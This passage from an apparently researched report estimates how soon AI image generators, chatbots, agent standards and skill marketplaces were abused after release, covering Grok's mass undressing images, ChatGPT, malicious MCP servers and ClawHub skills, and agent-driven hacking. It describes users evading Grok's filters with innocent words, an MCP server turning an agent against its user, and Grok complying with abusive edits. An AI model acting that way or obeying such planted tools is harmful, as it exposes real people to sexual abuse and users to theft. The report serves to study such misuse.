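The most quoted estimate is larger, at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000.

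Sampling error barely affects the estimate of 3 million, because 20,000 images are plenty for estimating a share of 65%. It matters more for the estimate for children, which is based on only 101 cases. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging who is a child would add to the uncertainty.

CCDH's definition of "sexualised" is a bigger problem. It included people in underwear or swimwear, so an ordinary beach photo could qualify. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that CCDH did not look at users' prompts and could not tell whether a picture had been sexual before Grok edited it. CCDH also did not say how many of the people shown had agreed, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says*. Some certainly had, because Indicator noticed adult performers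 asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention. The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of abusive ones is lower by an unknown amount.

Even a very large correction would not change the conclusion about scale. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images @Grok posted during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. TechSpot put the comparable figure for the other leading websites at 79 an hour combined. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, compared with 200,000 from the Times estimate and about 270,000 from CCDH's. If only one in a hundred of Oh's 160,000 images was abusive, @Grok would still have posted more than 1,000 abusive images within a day.

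Users were probably abusing Grok's image generator before New Year was over. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 of the @Grok account's images from 25 December to 1 January. The sample was incomplete, but 53% of the images, more than 10,000, showed people in minimal clothing. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 6%. In a separate collection of posts that mentioned @Grok, nearly all the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. Neither finding proves a lack of consent, but together they suggest that much of the activity was users editing pictures of strangers who were not famous.

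### After the restrictions

On 8 January X limited image creation through @Grok to paying users (several outlets date this to the 9th). Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell sharply. Paying users could still use @Grok to undress people in images, and Futurism noted that Grok's own website still produced far more graphic images for free. On 14 January X announced that @Grok would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing, and that X would block such images altogether where they were illegal. After that, Grok mostly did not respond to requests to show people in bikinis, but it still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

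AI Forensics continued sampling images and found that the share showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from more than half to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Most of that drop came before the second set of restrictions could have had much effect. The paywall is the obvious explanation, but users may also have been tiring of the joke, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

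*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that the abuse continued. It covers about 2 million public conversations with Grok, collected between 19 February and 27 March. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations with images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

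This 3% isn't directly comparable to the earlier 65% or 53%, because Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a real person, while the January counts went by how the image looked. The confirmed cases by then came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the total, which is some evidence that friction deters casual abusers more than committed ones. This sample alone contains enough cases to pass the 1,000 threshold, more than a month after X said it had dealt with the problem.

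A forecaster relying on company records would have seen almost none of this. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its app and website. In June 2026 the commissioner concluded that the companies had still not shown their safeguards worked. The European Union's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026, and by then the European Commission was also investigating Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

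### Which Grok release counts?

Grok could edit photographs long before the "Edit Image" button launched in December, though most accounts measure the lag from that launch and get a figure of days. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI gave @Grok the ability to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a better model that preserved people's faces more faithfully.

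Abuse had also started long before December. In early May 2025, Kolin Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat found users replying to women's photographs with the request "remove her clothes". Grok refused to produce full nudity but posted pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that dozens of users seemed to be doing this. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* noted that Grok began refusing such requests after the press coverage. Blocking some requests hardly restricted the feature, since image editing stayed open to everyone, so the May episode doesn't qualify as large-scale abuse. A stricter reader of the definition could disagree.

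The button may not have produced most of the images that researchers counted. It sent users to Grok's separate website, where they could edit an image and then download it or post it themselves. The Times, Oh and AI Forensics all counted images posted by the @Grok account, which users had been able to request since the spring. The button also doesn't explain the timing well, because the surge began on 31 December, about a week after the button became available and on the day of Musk's bikini picture. Fontana and colleagues nevertheless link the abuse to the December rollout, and the button probably contributed to it by showing millions of people that Grok could edit any photo on X.

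The companies told the commissioner that users had also got around the safeguards by using innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" to obtain explicit images. The safeguards may also have become weaker. Indicator cites a CNN report that, at a meeting before the surge, Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation.

April 2025 is the better release date to use for Grok's public edits. Counting from then, the first recorded abuse came after about a month and large-scale abuse after eight or nine months. As with Zoom, an existing capability attracted mass abuse only when its use suddenly jumped. The nine-day lag counted from the button's launch is still useful to someone deciding how to launch a more convenient version of an old feature, but it doesn't show that abusers needed only nine days to discover what Grok could do.

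Question marks in the table below mark uncertain dates, as before.

| Feature | Release | First recorded abuse | Large-scale abuse | Lag to first recorded abuse | Lag to large-scale abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning for fraud, any tool | No single date | March 2019 (?) | Not established | Unknown | Unknown |
| FakeApp face swaps | January 2018 | Late 2017 | December 2018 (?) | Negative | Up to 11 months |
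| DeepNude | 23 June 2019 | June 2019 (?) | 27 June 2019 | Under 4 days | 4 days |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | 24 August 2022 (?) | September 2023 (?) | Up to 2 days | Up to 13 months |
| ElevenLabs, celebrity clips | 23 January 2023 | 29 January 2023 | 1 February 2023 | 6 days | 9 days |
| ElevenLabs, Biden robocall | 23 January 2023 | 21 January 2024 | 21 January 2024 | 12 months | 12 months |
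| Grok, public photo edits | April 2025 | May 2025 (?) | 1 January 2026 (?) | About 1 month | 8 to 9 months |
| Grok Imagine model | July 2025 | 28 December 2025 (?) | 1 January 2026 (?) | Up to 5 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Grok "Edit Image" button | 23 December 2025 | 28 December 2025 (?) | 1 January 2026 (?) | 5 days | 9 days |

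## How soon were language models and AI agents abused?

OpenAI held back most of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it expected people to misuse it, but nine months later it had found no strong evidence that anyone had. About three weeks after the company released ChatGPT in 2022, criminals began showing each other code they had written with it. The timing has varied as much for AI agents. The first known malicious tool for a widely used agent standard appeared almost ten months after the standard launched, while a marketplace for agent add-ons received more than 1,000 malicious ones within about a month of opening.

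### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

GPT-2 was a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, citing fears of fake news articles, online impersonation and automated spam. It planned to release the larger ones one at a time and study the risks between releases, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes as staged release. The second version followed in May and the third in August, when OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the third could still change its plans for the fourth.

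When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported some discussion of the model's potential for spam and phishing but no actual instances of misuse. It also acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It had published the model's files, so it could not see what people did with them on their own computers. Only the smallest version had been public for nine months. The third version had been out for less than three, and the largest had only just been released.

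Misuse could easily have gone unnoticed. In late October 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a government website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. Weiss was running an experiment and had the comments withdrawn, so this was a demonstration rather than abuse. About a week later, OpenAI published its findings without mentioning the experiment.

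The staged release probably doesn't explain why there was so little misuse. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so a capable attacker did not have to wait for the official release. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently. But its partners at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and in a Cornell survey readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Perhaps abusers didn't lack convincing text, since a spammer needs only one good message and can send a million copies of it.

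ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The earliest documented criminal use is in *OPWNAI* (2023), a study of underground forums by the security company Check Point's research team. On 21 December, a forum member called USDoD, who also sold stolen databases, posted a file-encryption script. He said it was the first script he had created and confirmed that OpenAI's software had helped him finish it. On 29 December, another member shared a simple program for stealing files, and on 31 December a third explained how to use ChatGPT to build a marketplace for illegal goods.

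None of these posts involved a known victim. Check Point's analysts called the tools "pretty basic", and USDoD's script was harmless unless somebody adapted it. Because the posts show criminals experimenting, 21 December is a doubtful date for the first abuse. Abuse may also have begun earlier, since the analysts could find only people who chose to post about what they were doing. Still, Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, whose job was to watch for such abuse, told SC Media that he had not expected to see malicious tools "within two to three weeks".

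The three-week lag also depends on which release you count from, as it did with Grok. OpenAI had let anyone sign up for GPT-3, an earlier model that could already write simple code, since November 2021, and the lag from that date is 13 months. ChatGPT was free, easier to use and suddenly famous, which seems to have mattered more to the forum members than the underlying ability.

Large-scale abuse of ChatGPT began within eight months of its launch. In July 2023, the researchers Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. They found the network because some of the accounts had accidentally posted the chatbot's stock refusals, which begin with phrases such as "as an AI language model". This search would have missed more careful operators, so large-scale abuse may have started earlier.

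### The Model Context Protocol

An agent becomes useful to a thief once its owner connects it to something valuable. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools such as email and databases. Each connection runs through a small program called an MCP server, which anyone can write. By April 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs had shown that a malicious server could make an agent act against its user.

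The first known real case was postmark-mcp, a server that let AI assistants send email. It copied the name and code of a product from the email company Postmark. Its developer published it on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and on 17 September 2025 released a version that secretly sent him a copy of every email, according to The Hacker News (2025). That was almost ten months after MCP's release. Koi Security, a company that sells protection against such software, warned the public on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A public register of malicious packages listed it the next day (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

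Sources disagree about how long the server was available before it became malicious. Koi Security wrote that fifteen earlier versions had worked flawlessly and described a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malware. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the developer published all fifteen clean versions in two days, and the attack was a quick impersonation rather than a betrayal of trust built up over months.

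Nobody knows how many emails he received. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, treated each of those as an organisation and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. At the lower rate, he would have received 24,000 emails in the eight days before the warning. The true total would be below 1,000 only if that estimate were more than 24 times too high. An error that large is possible, because automated systems account for many npm downloads and one organisation can download a package repeatedly. Koi's estimate therefore makes large-scale abuse likely but doesn't confirm it.

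### ClawHub

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025, and it went by several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing particular jobs. The project's public marketplace for skills is ClawHub, originally called ClawdHub.

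The marketplace was open by 6 January 2026, the date of OpenClaw's user guide *ClawdHub* (2026), which explains how to search the site and publish on it. Release notes from two days later, OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), list new documentation for the marketplace. It may have opened slightly earlier, which would make the lags below slightly longer.

The first malicious add-on, disguised as a trading bot, appeared on 27 January, according to *ClawHavoc*, a reconstruction of the attack by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious software in public code libraries, counted 28 by 29 January. From 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, including 354 from a single account. Most were built to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency.

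Koi Security made the attack public on 1 February. According to *ASTELD* (2026), its audit had found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or about 12%. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives a figure of more than 230 for almost the same period. By 5 February, Antiy CERT had identified at least 1,184 malicious add-ons across ClawHub's history, including those its operators had already removed. ClawHub therefore passed the threshold for large-scale abuse about 30 days after the guide appeared and nine days after the first malicious add-on.

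Two accounts uploaded 90% of the 1,184 malicious add-ons, and a threshold of 1,000 items is easy to cross when uploading another takes almost no effort. The number of people harmed is unknown. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious add-ons still online with 14,285 downloads in total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers had inflated download counts to make their add-ons look popular.

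The share of malicious add-ons also depends on when it was measured. The security company Bitdefender classed about 17% of the add-ons it analysed from the first few weeks as malicious, according to Unit 42. *ASTELD* cites a larger Bitdefender scan that found at least 824 malicious add-ons among more than 10,700, or roughly 8%. By then, honest developers were adding to the marketplace very quickly, so the number of attacks could have grown even as the percentage fell.

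### Why ten months for one and three weeks for the other?

Weak vetting made the attack on ClawHub easy. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that nothing distinguished the attackers' twelve accounts in advance from those of honest newcomers. But weak vetting, the usual explanation for the attack, doesn't explain why ClawHub's lag was so much shorter than MCP's, because npm let almost anyone publish too.

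Adoption explains more of the difference between MCP and ClawHub. When Anthropic introduced MCP, it was a technical standard with few users, who had to gather servers from many places. ClawHub served a single product, Clawdbot, which was about to become extremely popular. On 26 January Clawdbot had 31,795 stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. Four days later it had over 114,000, according to Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. ClawHub had been open for three weeks with no recorded abuse when the first malicious add-on arrived on 27 January. The mass upload began on 31 January. The attackers therefore seem to have been drawn by the growing number of users, as they were at Zoom.

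The attackers also had little to invent, because the add-ons delivered password-stealing programs that criminals were already using elsewhere. Many of OpenClaw's early users were programmers and cryptocurrency traders with something worth stealing. Android criminals had similarly copied existing apps, but they took 28 months to mount a mass attack on Google's store because they had to wait for smartphones to spread. OpenClaw's users could install it on computers they already owned.

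Part of the gap may exist because abuse was easier to detect on ClawHub. Everything there was in one place, so Koi could audit the entire marketplace within days. MCP servers were scattered across the internet, and an earlier malicious one could have gone unnoticed. MCP's true lag may therefore be shorter than ten months, though ClawHub's can't be much shorter than it appears.

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced skills, which are add-ons for Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Independent websites soon began to index them. In January 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two of these sites for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). Automated checks flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran those in isolated test systems baited with fake passwords and keys, manually reviewed the 762 that misbehaved, and confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker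 had made more than half of the 157.

Abuse of these add-ons therefore began within about three months, but Liu and colleagues found only 0.16% of them to be malicious, while Koi found 12% at ClawHub. Part of the difference is due to method, since Liu and colleagues counted only add-ons that they had observed behaving maliciously. Most of it is probably real, because the two sites mainly listed whatever their software found on GitHub, and neither had anything like ClawHub's sudden fame.

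OpenClaw's developers responded by removing malicious add-ons, hiding any add-on that three users reported, and introducing automated scanners. It is hard to tell whether this worked. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found 65,175 add-ons on ClawHub in June 2026, almost twice as many as in March. Three scanners had checked 61,990 of them and gave conflicting results for 23,702. In a smaller set of 276 that the researchers could verify, the best scanner flagged 61% of the add-ons that human experts thought worth a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. An add-on can merit a closer look on much less evidence than would prove it malicious, so these figures don't show how many attackers remained. They do mean that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety, and that nobody can reliably date a second wave from the scanners' results.

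### Agents as attack tools

Criminals can also use agents to attack people who have never used one. Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025 and released the full version on 22 May. OpenAI released a rival, Codex, in April.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic disrupted the operation in July, about five months after Claude Code's preview and two months after its full release.

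A second report, in November 2025, described an espionage campaign that Anthropic had noticed in mid-September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. That percentage measures labour and is a poor measure of success. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

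Liu and colleagues are almost certainly mistaken in saying that the espionage group weaponised agent skills. By their own account, skills reached Claude Code in October 2025, a month after Anthropic noticed the campaign. A forecaster who copied the claim would record abuse of skills before they existed.

By June 2026 the known cases included one in which an amateur had breached 14 companies. If each organisation counts as one victim, neither that case nor Anthropic's two comes close to 1,000. The 17 extortion victims surely held records on far more than 1,000 people, but Anthropic did not publish a total. The threshold was easy to reach with fake add-ons or fake images, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Break-ins take longer and each can do much more damage, so "not established" in the table below doesn't mean the harm was minor.

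On 26 August 2025, attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The code used AI coding agents that victims had already installed, such as Claude Code, to help look for passwords and keys. The security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub access keys among the stolen data. But many victims had no such agent, and ordinary code stole much of the data, so that total doesn't establish that agents were abused on a large scale.

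Because Anthropic runs its own models, it can read what an attacker asked for and what the model did, while a victim or a police force usually sees only the damage. Its reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of abuse has happened.

Anthropic's reports are much weaker evidence about when abuse first began or how common it is. Anthropic sees only its own customers. A criminal who runs a freely downloadable model at home will never appear in its reports, and one it bans can move to a competitor. The company also chooses which cases to describe, and it has reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing ones and publicise those that make it look vigilant and its product look powerful. A longer list of cases next year could come from more abuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish, and outsiders can't tell which. After the November report, several security researchers complained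 that it contained too little technical detail for anyone to check.

Disclosure can also come late. OpenAI had records of every ChatGPT conversation from the first day, but it published its first report on state-linked hackers, covering five groups, in February 2024, more than 14 months after launch. Check Point had no access to those records, but it documented criminals' interest in ChatGPT within six weeks of launch by reading their forums.

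In the table below, a question mark again means the date is uncertain. GPT-2's lags are lower limits because OpenAI had found no misuse when it published its findings.

| Feature | Release | First recorded abuse | Large-scale abuse | Lag to first recorded abuse | Lag to large-scale abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | February 2019 | None found by November 2019 | None found by November 2019 | Over 9 months (?) | Over 9 months (?) |
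| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 21 December 2022 (?) | July 2023 (?) | 3 weeks | Up to 8 months |
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | 17 September 2025 (?) | Not established | 10 months | Unknown |
| Claude Code, used to attack others | 24 February 2025 | July 2025 (?) | Not established | 5 months | Unknown |
| Claude Code, turned on its own users | 24 February 2025 | 26 August 2025 (?) | Not established | 6 months | Unknown |
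| Skills for coding agents | October 2025 | January 2026 (?) | Not established | Up to 3 months | Unknown |
| ClawHub | 6 January 2026 (?) | 27 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 (?) | 3 weeks | About 1 month |

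## Do crime figures and criminal forums show a change after AI releases?

To find out whether crime has risen after an AI release, researchers need figures collected in the same way before and after it, and an estimate of what would have happened without it. Documented cases of abuse don't show an increase, because a fraudster who starts writing scam emails with ChatGPT may send no more of them than before. Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem, partly because some harms are more likely to be reported than others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents and warned that reporting bias may hide how common the harms are.

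Reports of malicious activity rose sharply around the time of ChatGPT's release, but AI probably did not cause most of the increase. Up to mid-2026, members of criminal forums used AI mainly for spam, fake accounts and petty fraud. In autumn 2026, figures and warnings from Britain, Japan and the United States pointed to a rise in AI-assisted hacking, though none shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

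### Reports after ChatGPT's release

Interrupted time series analysis estimates the effect of an event that researchers can't stage as an experiment. They fit a line to the figures from before the event, extend it as a guess at what would otherwise have happened, and measure how far the later figures depart from it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied the method to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using this equation:

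Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × time after intervention + error

Y is the number of reports in a given week, β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly trend before the release. "Intervention" is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so β₂ is the immediate jump. "Time after intervention" counts the weeks since the release, so β₃ is the change in the weekly trend.

Luu and Samuel used two sets of reports. The first came from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) after an attack or spam. The site publishes only its latest 30 days of data, so Luu and Samuel recovered older figures from the Internet Archive and assembled 464 million reports. The second set was 281,115 reports from Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

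| | Malicious IP addresses | Crypto-scam reports |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Weekly trend before release (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| 95% interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |
| Same interval in the stricter model | 518,000 to 1,720,000 | 58 to 1,342 |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

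The trend line for malicious addresses had reached about 4.6 million a week by the release, so the jump was an increase of roughly 24%. The trend line for crypto scams had reached about 950 a week, so that jump was about 76%.

Neither jump is likely to be due to chance. Each week's figure tends to resemble the previous week's, so a simple regression understates the uncertainty. Both jumps remained statistically significant in the stricter model, which accounts for this and, in the scam data, for the price of Bitcoin.

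The trends are much less certain. In the main model, scam reports grew faster after the release, which Luu and Samuel interpret as a sustained effect, but in the stricter model the interval for that change includes zero. For malicious addresses, the gap between the actual figures and the old trend shrank by 16,670 a week. Luu and Samuel call this decrease trivial compared with the jump. Over the 48 weeks to the end of October 2023, however, it would add up to about 790,000 and cancel roughly 70% of the jump, though that estimate is also uncertain.

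The scam figures are also inconsistent. The published coefficients imply about 163,000 reports over the whole period, far fewer than the stated 281,115. Either the regression left out many reports or one of the numbers is wrong. The same calculation for malicious addresses comes within 2% of the stated total.

Even if the numbers are right, ChatGPT may not have caused the jumps. Luu and Samuel chose the date of the break in advance and didn't test other dates in their robustness checks. A model like this can show a jump on a given date if the figures rose at any time near it, so a rise that began in October or February might have produced a similar result. Repeating the analysis with false dates would have shown whether the jump was specific to 30 November.

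The main models also have no control series, a comparable set of figures that ChatGPT should not have affected. A good one would count attacks that a chatbot can't help with but that the same people report in the same way. If those reports had also jumped, something other than ChatGPT would probably be responsible.

Other events could also have affected these figures. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Its collapse gave scammers many desperate customers to target and gave everyone else a reason to report suspicious schemes. Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin captures little of that. Chainabuse had opened only in May 2022, so its reports may have increased partly because more people had heard of it. The AbuseIPDB data include just one December, right after the release, so the model can't separate the effect of ChatGPT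 from any change in attacks that happens every December. Some administrators also connect their security software directly to AbuseIPDB, so the count can rise when more administrators connect, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

An immediate jump is also hard to reconcile with how criminals adopt a tool. The earliest criminal use of ChatGPT that Check Point found on forums was a beginner's script, posted three weeks after the release. To attack from another million addresses a week, criminals would also need control of many more machines or connections, which a chatbot doesn't supply. If they had gradually learned to use ChatGPT, the main sign should have been a steeper trend in malicious addresses after the release, but the trend flattened. Perhaps the real increase was gradual and appears as a step only because of the statistical model, in which case its start date is unknown.

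Luu and Samuel advise caution about cause and effect. Their results are reasonable evidence that reports in 2023 were above the earlier trend, but weak evidence that ChatGPT was the reason. A forecaster shouldn't use them to argue that large-scale abuse of ChatGPT began on the day it launched.

### What criminals told each other

Crime figures rarely show which tools an attacker used. Forum posts can show this, but not how much crime resulted. The largest study of these posts is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, which first appeared in March 2026. It draws on a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The researchers searched the collection for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude" and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They used software to group these by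 topic, then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The researchers found much discussion of AI but little sign that it had changed hacking. Novices could already get ready-made attack scripts, often for free, so being unable to code had not held them back much. Experienced programmers saved some time on routine work, as programmers at legitimate companies did. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw, and no significant evidence that novices had succeeded with "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safety restrictions. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

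AI was more useful in businesses that already depended on volume. Forum members filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, sold machine-written e-books and automated parts of romance scams. Many of these schemes made only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of work. A few scammers complained that they had fewer victims because lonely people were now turning to chatbots for company.

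In spring 2023, one seller offered AI-generated nudes of "any girl" at $1 each, or 90 for $75. Hughes and colleagues see such services as a sign that safeguards had some effect, since customers were paying for images they couldn't easily make themselves. They suggest tracking the price as a measure of how well safeguards work. Grok's public photo edits later brought that price to zero.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, reached a similar conclusion about hacking and fraud from a much smaller sample, which included invitation-only and vetted forums. Working with the security company Flare Systems, they searched for discussions of malicious AI between January and July 2025. Of the 12,707 threads they found, they hand-coded 163, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums.

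These forum members were still mostly experimenting. They discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but only six of those came up in more than two conversations, and experienced members dismissed several as scams. A few worried that AI companies would report them to the police, or that a criminal chatbot would steal their data. Ideas for fraud were more developed than ideas for malware. One seller advertised a system that would phone victims, talk to them "exactly like a real person" and get the codes that protect their bank accounts. The advertisement doesn't prove that the system worked or that anyone bought it.

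Dupont and colleagues excluded conversations about pornographic and non-consensual images, which they considered peripheral to their question. That was reasonable for a study of how hackers adopt new technology. But some of the shortest lags occurred in image abuse, so the study does not show that abusers in general were slow to take up AI.

Successful criminals may also keep their methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, people would be selling tools and guides on the forums, as they did with earlier techniques. This argument is fairly convincing for cheap, popular kinds of crime. It is much less convincing for professional gangs and hardly applies to state hackers, who have no reason to sell what they know. The researchers acknowledge that they can learn little from their data about the use of cloned voices and video to defraud companies.

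AI companies see some misuse that forum researchers miss. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that dangerous users now stood out by their ability to orchestrate attacks rather than by their technical skill. That suggests a bigger change than the forums showed, but the two findings are compatible because the accounts Anthropic detected and banned are a very different sample from people chatting on forums. Neither sample can show whether the total number of attacks rose.

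Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the collection to 175,290 threads. They found that forum members had begun using Claude for programming on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Most used it to write ordinary software. Members would announce that they had finished a program with AI, then complain that they couldn't make money from it. AI agents mostly handled dull administrative jobs and ran bots. The researchers still concluded that AI had not seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

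### Autumn 2026

The outlook changed within months. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents.

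The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses and break in. Security professionals built these frameworks for authorised tests. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The NCSC said the best-known framework at the time was Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

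None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Security companies were also tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat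 companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Some were so busy that they turned away clients, and they blamed AI, although others disagreed (Kobie, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, 2026).

These reports partly supersede the forum studies, so citing the March paper, or even its July update, as proof that AI has barely affected hacking is now out of date. The forum researchers had found hardly any discussion of agents carrying out the practical work of cybercrime, but a few months later the NCSC named six frameworks that attackers might use.

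Hughes and colleagues' explanation of how change would happen has held up better. They argued that criminals rarely invent technology and usually adapt what industry has built, as attackers did with the testing frameworks. They had also described an active trade in chatbot accounts on the forums, and the NCSC identified illegal resale of access to AI models as one reason the new attacks were cheap. Part of the supply chain was therefore visible on the forums before the authorities reported the attacks.

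September 2026 is a possible start date for large-scale hacking with agents, about a year and a half after the preview of Claude Code. But the NCSC gave no counts to compare with the threshold of 1,000, and the frameworks are separate products with their own release dates.

The September date is also uncertain. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, he wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The agency may have taken up to three months to recognise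 the change. Or Martin's and the NCSC's accounts may both be accurate, because attackers can switch to AI without carrying out more attacks overall.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

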